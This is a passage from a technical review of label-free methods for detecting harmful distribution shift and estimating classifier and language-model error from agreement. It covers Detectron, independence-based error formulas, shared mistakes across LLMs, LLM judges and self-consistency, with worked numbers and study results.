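2. Set aside the target inputs on which it disagrees with the original classifier, and train another on the rest. Train up to five in this way.
3. Calculate the fraction of the target sample on which at least one of them disagreed.
4. Repeat these steps with 100 samples of the same size from held-out source data.
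5. Raise the alarm if the target fraction is above the 95th percentile of the source fractions.

In training, each of the N target inputs has weight 1/(N + 1), and each source example has weight 1. With ten target inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 10/11, less than getting one more source example right. This weighting serves the same purpose as Rejectron's n + 1 copies without enlarging the dataset.

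Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs it used for training, because a sample of ten is too small to split. The classifiers can memorise which answers to avoid, and if they train for too long, they disagree on nearly every input. A high disagreement rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate on source samples that went through the same procedure.

That comparison also sets the significance level. If the distributions are the same, the target sample is like one more source sample, so its disagreement rate exceeds the threshold about 5% of the time. This requires no assumption about the target labels. But the 5% rate applies to each test separately, so a hospital that ran the test daily would expect about 18 false alarms a year.

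A second version averages the class probabilities from the original classifier and the constrained disagreement classifiers for each input. It then calculates the *entropy* of each average, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes, and compares the entropies for target inputs with those for source inputs.

### Power at small sample sizes

The *power* of a test is how often it detects a shift when one has occurred. Ginsberg and colleagues measured it on 100 random target samples of each size, with the false-alarm rate set to 5%. The last column gives the best result from seven other methods, chosen separately for each row. All figures are percentages.

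| Target data | Sample size | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test set) | 10 | 37 | 35 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test set) | 20 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test set) | 50 | 83 | 92 | 74 |
| Tumour patches | 10 | 97 | 97 | 42 |
| Tumour patches | 20 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Tumour patches | 50 | 96 | 100 | 89 |
| Heart-disease records | 10 | 24 | 45 | 15 |
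| Heart-disease records | 20 | 57 | 88 | 51 |
| Heart-disease records | 50 | 82 | 100 | 98 |

Detectron performed impressively on tumour patches, almost always detecting the shift from ten unlabelled patches, while the other methods missed it more than half the time. On CIFAR-10.1, its lead at 10 and 20 images is within the standard errors of about 5 points. The claim that it beats every other method is also too broad, since the disagreement version did worse than the best alternative on 50 heart-disease records.

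The test is meant to detect harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. In one experiment, the original classifier was more likely to be wrong on the inputs where the classifiers disagreed first, which suggests that disagreement is related to harm. But all three shifts in the table reduce accuracy, so these results don't show how often Detectron would ignore a harmless change. An alarm is a good reason to label some target data before withdrawing the classifier.

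### What each method promises

| | Rejectron | TDS learning | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Few accepted mistakes on target data and few rejections on source data | Low target error if it accepts; acceptance if the input distributions are the same | About 5% false alarms if the distributions are the same |
| Assumption about true labels | A candidate gives the true label on both distributions | A candidate has low error on both distributions | None for the false-alarm rate |
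| Models | Two-class candidate sets with limited VC dimension | Mostly simple rules, such as halfspaces and decision trees, with restrictions on the source inputs | Any classifier that can learn from weighted examples |
| Computation | Up to 1/ε searches for the best candidate, often intractable | Polynomial for origin-centred halfspaces, much slower for many other rules | Up to 500 short training runs in advance and 5 per target sample |

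Detectron is the only one of the three that a hospital could readily use with an existing neural network. Its training runs start from the original classifier, and in one test with samples of 100 images, about ten batches of training were enough to separate shifted from unshifted data almost perfectly. Detectron limits the chance of a false alarm, but not how often it misses a harmful shift. A TDS algorithm instead limits the chance of accepting a bad classifier.

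Detectron may raise no alarm even when the classifier's error is high. It looks only for a change from the source data, so it can miss a classifier that was poor from the start. The meaning of the labels may also have changed without any change in the inputs. Or the sample may not include a group on which the classifier does poorly. If 5% of patients belong to such a group, a random sample of 20 will include none of them 36% of the time. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that Detectron can miss harmful shifts if the original classifier's model type is poorly suited to the task, because the constrained disagreement classifiers are of the same type.

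When a test raises no alarm, how reassuring that is depends on the test's power against the shift that has occurred. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance of a harmful shift, tests ten inputs and gets no alarm. If the shift would be as easy to detect as the one in the tumour data, that chance falls to about 3%. If it would be as hard to detect as the one in CIFAR-10.1, the chance falls only to about 40%. The hospital can't tell from its unlabelled sample which case it is in.

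## When does agreement among several models show that they are right?

Agreement among several models shows that they are right only to the extent that they don't share mistakes. If three two-class classifiers make independent mistakes and all do better than chance, their rates of agreement determine the error of each one, without labels and however the distribution has shifted. But if they share mistakes, the same calculation can greatly underestimate their errors. Language models from different companies share many mistakes, so their agreement is useful evidence that they are right but far from proof.

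### Three classifiers with independent errors

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the target errors of three tumour classifiers. Their errors are independent if knowing that some of them are wrong on a patch tells us nothing about whether another is. Classifiers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement(1, 2) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

Let c = 1 − 2e be a classifier's *edge* over chance, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. Multiplying out the formula above gives:

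2 × agreement(1, 2) − 1 = c₁ × c₂

Write b₁₂ for the left-hand side, which we can measure without labels. Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns. Three classifiers give three equations with three unknowns, and we can isolate c₁ by multiplying the two equations that contain it and dividing by the third:

c₁² = b₁₂ × b₁₃ / b₂₃

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patches, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then b₁₂ is 0.48, b₁₃ is 0.32 and b₂₃ is 0.24, so c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Classifier 1's edge is therefore 0.8, and its error is (1 − 0.8)/2, or 10%. The same steps give errors of 20% for classifier 2 and 30% for classifier 3.

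The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Classifiers with errors of 90%, 80% and 70% would agree exactly as often, so the calculation needs the assumption that the classifiers beat chance. Knowing this about one of them is enough, because all three values of b are positive, which means the three edges have the same sign.

Small errors in the agreement rates can change the error estimates a lot when some classifiers are weak. If classifiers 2 and 3 happened to agree on 60% of a sample instead of 62%, b₂₃ would fall to 0.20 and the estimated error of classifier 1 would fall from 10% to 6.2%.

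### Shared mistakes

Now suppose a tenth of the patches have a stain that makes all three classifiers give the same wrong answer. On the other patches, their errors are still independent, with the same rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Classifier 1's true error is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

The agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, because the classifiers always agree on the stained patches. The values of b are now 0.532, 0.388 and 0.316, and the formula gives c₁ = 0.808, or an error of 9.6%. The estimate has barely changed, although the true error has almost doubled.

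The agreement rates would be exactly the same if the tenth of patches were so easy that all three classifiers got them right. The formula's estimates are close to the true errors in that case:

| Classifier | Estimated error | True error if all are right on the tenth | True error if all are wrong on the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 9% | 19% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 18% | 28% |
| 3 | 26.0% | 27% | 37% |

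With a fourth classifier, we can test whether the errors are independent. If they are, then b₁₂ × b₃₄, b₁₃ × b₂₄ and b₁₄ × b₂₃ must be equal, because each is the product of all four edges. Suppose the fourth classifier is wrong on 40% of ordinary patches and on all the stained ones. The three products are then 0.092, 0.081 and 0.077, so a large enough sample would show that the errors are dependent. But the products would be the same if all four classifiers were right on every stained patch, so the test can't distinguish shared mistakes from shared successes.

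### Weaker assumptions about independence

The formula can fail even if no stain misleads the classifiers, because some classes may be harder to recognise than others. Suppose that half of the patches contain tumour, and that each of three classifiers misses 40% of the tumours but never mislabels a normal patch, so each has an error of 20%. Even if they miss tumours independently, their errors are not independent overall, because they all occur on tumour patches. Each pair agrees on 76% of patches, so the formula gives an error of 13.9% instead of 20%.

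In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) let each classifier have a different error rate for each class. They assume only that the classifiers' answers are independent given the true class. With two classes and three classifiers, the seven unknowns are the share of tumour patches and two error rates for each classifier. Three classifiers can give eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. This is just enough to find the unknowns, except that the two classes could be swapped.

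The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm finds them by repetition. It can start by treating the majority answer on each patch as the true class and estimating the class shares and every classifier's error rates from those answers. It then uses these estimates to calculate the probability of each class for each patch, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

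Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect test for comparison. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) adapts their solutions to classifiers. One of its models needs only two classifiers but uses two unlabelled datasets. Each dataset provides three independent numbers, giving six numbers for six unknowns: two error rates for each classifier and the share of positives in each dataset. Two hospitals with different tumour rates could provide the data, but the classifiers' error rates for each class would have to be the same at both.

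For two-class tasks with many classifiers, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use a product structure like the one in the simple formula. Code each prediction as +1 or −1, and let p be the share of positives. If the predictions are independent given the true class, the covariance of any two classifiers is:

4p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

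where J is a classifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The covariances therefore rank the classifiers by J even if p is unknown, and a similar calculation for groups of three supplies p.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, drop the requirement that the classifiers' errors be independent. Three classifiers then have at least six unknowns (three error rates and the rate of shared mistakes for each pair) but only three agreement rates, which many solutions fit. Platanios and colleagues choose among these solutions by solving an optimisation problem, and their estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy on two real datasets. But any rule that selects the solution with the least dependence would give the wrong error rates in the stain example, where independent errors of 9.6%, 17.1% and 26.0% fit the agreement rates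 perfectly.

Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) later replaced the optimisation with a probabilistic model that also combines the classifiers' outputs into one answer. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints between classes. For example, if nothing can be both an animal and a city, a system that labels one item as both must have made a mistake. These constraints can expose an error that every classifier shares, which agreement alone can't do, but only if the error breaks one of them.

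### Three independent views

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, apply the idea to a single model. They assume that each input splits into three parts, or *views*, that are independent given the true class, and that the model's loss is a sum of contributions from the three views. For example, a tumour classifier might add up scores from three separate tests on the same patient.

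Their method averages the products of these scores over unlabelled target data. Because the views are independent given the class, each average is a sum over the classes of the class's share multiplied by each view's average score within that class. Solving these equations gives the class shares and the within-class averages, and from them the model's expected loss. Unlike Dawid and Skene's model, the method doesn't require the predictions to take only a few values, so it also covers losses that depend on the model's probabilities.

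A theorem states how the number of unlabelled inputs the method needs depends on the chosen accuracy and probability of failure. That number doesn't depend on the size of the input or on how far the target distribution is from the source, but it increases if a class is rare or if the views hardly distinguish two classes. The method recovers the classes without their labels, so Steinhardt and Liang match them to labels in the way that gives the model the lowest loss. This makes the estimate too optimistic if two labels swap meanings on the target data.

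They built each image in their experiment from three pictures of the same handwritten digit, taking every third pixel from each, which guarantees three independent views. When they then changed the brightness across the test images, the method estimated the loss accurately even under strong distortion. This confirms that the calculation works when the views are independent, but few real images come in independent parts.

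Steinhardt and Liang also relax the assumption. A digit such as 4 can be written in several styles, and the style affects every part of the picture. The views only need to be independent given the style, provided their outputs carry enough information to tell the styles apart. For the tumour classifiers, the styles could be combinations of class and stain. Someone would still have to know which class each combination belongs to. If every classifier calls the dark normal patches "tumour", no one could tell from the predictions that they are normal.

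### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models fine-tuned from the same foundation model tend to share mistakes, which can make agreement-on-the-line estimates inaccurate. Two studies from 2025 found that language models from different companies often share mistakes too.

When two models answer multiple-choice questions, their errors can be related in two ways. They may be wrong on the same questions, and they may choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They used public results from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm:

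| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Models had more errors in common when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, were similar in size or were more accurate. According to the regression fitted for Helm, two models of average accuracy would give the same answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 74% for two models one standard deviation more accurate than average.

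The comparison with random answers overstates how much the models have in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key would add to the effect, since good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. But tempting options still matter to someone relying on agreement, whatever makes them tempting, because they can lead models to agree on a wrong answer.

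Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both kinds of dependence in one measure, *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks one at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options, by chance they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If each model puts all its probability on one option per question and they agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, compared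 with 0 for independent models.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two sets of difficult questions, CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. But a developer can't use CAPA to check for shared mistakes on unlabelled data, because the expected agreement depends on the models' accuracy.

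Agreement is weaker evidence that models are right when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If they err independently and choose wrong options at random, they agree on 52% of questions, and the shared answer is right 94% of the time. If they have the same accuracy but are both wrong on 20% of questions, and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, they agree more often, on 72% of questions, but the shared answer is right only 83% of the time.

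### One model as the judge of another

Developers often use one language model as a judge of another's answers. If the judge simply marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own, then:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = (share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer) − (share on which only the judge is wrong)

Kim and colleagues tested judges of this kind on both leaderboards. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. A stronger model is more often right where the judge is wrong, and the judge marks those answers as mistakes.

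Goel and colleagues tested nine judges that marked written answers from 39 models as correct or incorrect without an answer key, on up to 8,707 questions. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with CAPA. Some of this reflects accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they adjusted for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave a small model from its own family a score of 71% and a larger Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so a developer who chose between them by the judge's score would have picked the less accurate one. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

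### Estimating accuracy from a consensus

Agreement can help a developer estimate a model's overall accuracy or find the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the other. A score could rank every wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than every right one without showing whether 5% or 50% of the answers are wrong, and even a perfect estimate of overall accuracy doesn't show where the mistakes are.

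In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed eye charts to versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. The letter E on these charts points in one of four directions. Each model ran in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode. To estimate overall accuracy, the researchers used the majority answer for each letter, across all models, modes and operators, in place of the answer key.

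| Model, fast mode | Agreement with the consensus | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Grok | 67.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemini | 44.2% | 43.0% |

Across all eight combinations of model and mode, the correlation between agreement with the consensus and accuracy was 0.998. The estimates were also close to the actual accuracies.

The result is striking because the models often disagreed, with all four giving the same answer for only 31.8% of the letters in fast mode. They also made different mistakes. In fast mode, Grok tended to answer "right" when it was wrong, while Claude tended to answer "down", so the correct answer could win the vote even when several models missed it. On the chart where every E pointed up, Claude and Gemini scored 0% in fast mode, and the consensus depended on GPT and Grok. A consensus of only Claude and Gemini would have been much worse.

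Eight points from seven charts are also limited evidence. On four of the charts, every letter pointed the same way, so the 61 letters on each were hardly separate tests. Each model contributed to the consensus used to judge it, and Wasif and colleagues say this makes the match look slightly better than it should. They also note that the consensus works only where the most common answer is right.

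### Finding wrong answers with a second model

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, address the task of ranking single answers. One model writes an answer, and a second model, the verifier, reads it. Language models process text in pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. *Cross-model perplexity* measures how unlikely the verifier finds the tokens in the answer:

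perplexity = exp( −average of ln(verifier's probability for each answer token) )

If the verifier assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 to the three tokens of an answer, the perplexity is about 6.1, compared with 1.1 if it assigns 0.9 to each. A high perplexity suggests that the answer is wrong. A related measure, *cross-model entropy*, is how uncertain the verifier is at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose. The verifier reads the answer once, which takes less compute than writing its own.

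Gorbett and Jana judged these scores by *AUROC* (another name for AUC), which here is the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The verifier can help most when the first model is confident but wrong, because the first model's own probabilities don't reveal the error.

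They also compared their measures with methods that need more computation. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points. TriviaQA consists of factual questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without it | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
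| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Whether the verifier's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Variation among ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Comparing the two models' answers worked better than either new measure on every dataset, and much better on mathematics. The advantage of the new measures is therefore that they need less computation. Which of the new measures works better depends on the task, and a developer without labels can't check which one to use.

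Cross-model perplexity also fails when the verifier has the same knowledge gaps as the first model. On TriviaQA, for one pair of models whose accuracies differed by one point, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85. All the models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones. The signal could be weaker for larger models, since more accurate models share more mistakes.

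### When a model agrees with itself

Asking one model the same question many times is easier than finding a second model, but the repeated answers share the same biases and errors. On the eye charts, Gemini's fast mode gave every letter on a uniform chart the same direction in 96% of trials, but its accuracy across the charts was 43%.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. The participants used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked for 50 answers to each question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. *Self-agreement* is the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. In every comparison, it correlated positively with whether that answer was right, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

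The largest model was the most consistent on GPQA, but not the most accurate. Its self-agreement averaged 89%, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Two of its answers to the same question would differ at most 21% of the time on average, so a method that uses disagreement to estimate error, such as the Generalization Disagreement Equality, would greatly underestimate the model's error.

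Part of the agreement came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the middle-sized model's most common answer kept the same content across the orderings for only 35% of them. A developer can use this test without labels to find answers that are consistent only because the model tends to pick a particular letter.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, changed the questions instead of repeating them. They gave 200 questions from each of four financial datasets to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each kind of change, such as paraphrasing, translation or reordering the options, they compared the answers to the original question and three variants. A consistency score of 1 means all the answers were the same.

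| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistency is informative, since the error rate is almost six times as high in the inconsistent group. Keeping only consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of the mistakes would remain because the consistent group is so large.

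Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the consistent mistakes were identical across all variants, and take this as evidence of stable errors. For multiple-choice questions, however, this follows from their scoring. If one of four answers differs, the score falls to 0.59, so a score of 0.8 or higher requires all four to be the same. The counts fit this explanation, since 942 consistent mistakes had identical answers and the three multiple-choice datasets produced the same number of consistent mistakes. For the same reason, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 can't remove any multiple-choice mistakes, so the finding that the threshold hardly matters is less informative than it seems.

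Both studies found that different companies' models share mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, including 159 on which both were consistent. If the models had failed independently, both would have been wrong on about 45. Many of the 282 items are variants of the same question, so they are not all separate failures. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a given Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. These figures come from only 12 to 15 questions per pair, and the difference was not statistically significant for the largest Claude model.

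### What is guaranteed

The language-model studies report how well a signal worked on questions whose answers the researchers knew, but none provides a guarantee for a new set of questions. The formula for three classifiers and the theorem of Steinhardt and Liang provide guarantees, but only under assumptions about independence that a developer can't fully check without labels. Steinhardt and Liang leave open whether an estimate is possible when three views are partly dependent, and whether two independent views are enough for an upper bound.

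As with two classifiers, disagreement gives a lower bound on error without any such assumption, but no upper bound. In the eye-chart study, the four fast models disagreed among themselves on 68.2% of the letters in the matched sessions. At least one of the four must have been wrong on each of those letters, so their average error across all letters in these sessions was at least 17%.

Labelling a random sample of the answers on which the models agree would give an upper bound on the error rate among those answers. Kim et al. and Zhang et al. also recommend checking agreement against labelled data before relying on it.
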